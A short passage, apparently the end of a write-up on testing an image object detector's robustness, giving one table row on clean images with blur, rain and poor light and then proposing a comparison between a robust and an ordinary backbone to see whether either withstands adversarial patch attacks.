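| Clean images with blur, rain and poor light | The detector is unreliable without an attacker, and a gain under attack may not justify using it |

Running the same tests on a detector with an ordinary backbone, trained on the same perturbed images, would show whether the robust backbone helps against these attacks. If both detectors fail on patches, a more robust ImageNet checkpoint is unlikely to fix the problem, and the training images are the first thing to change.
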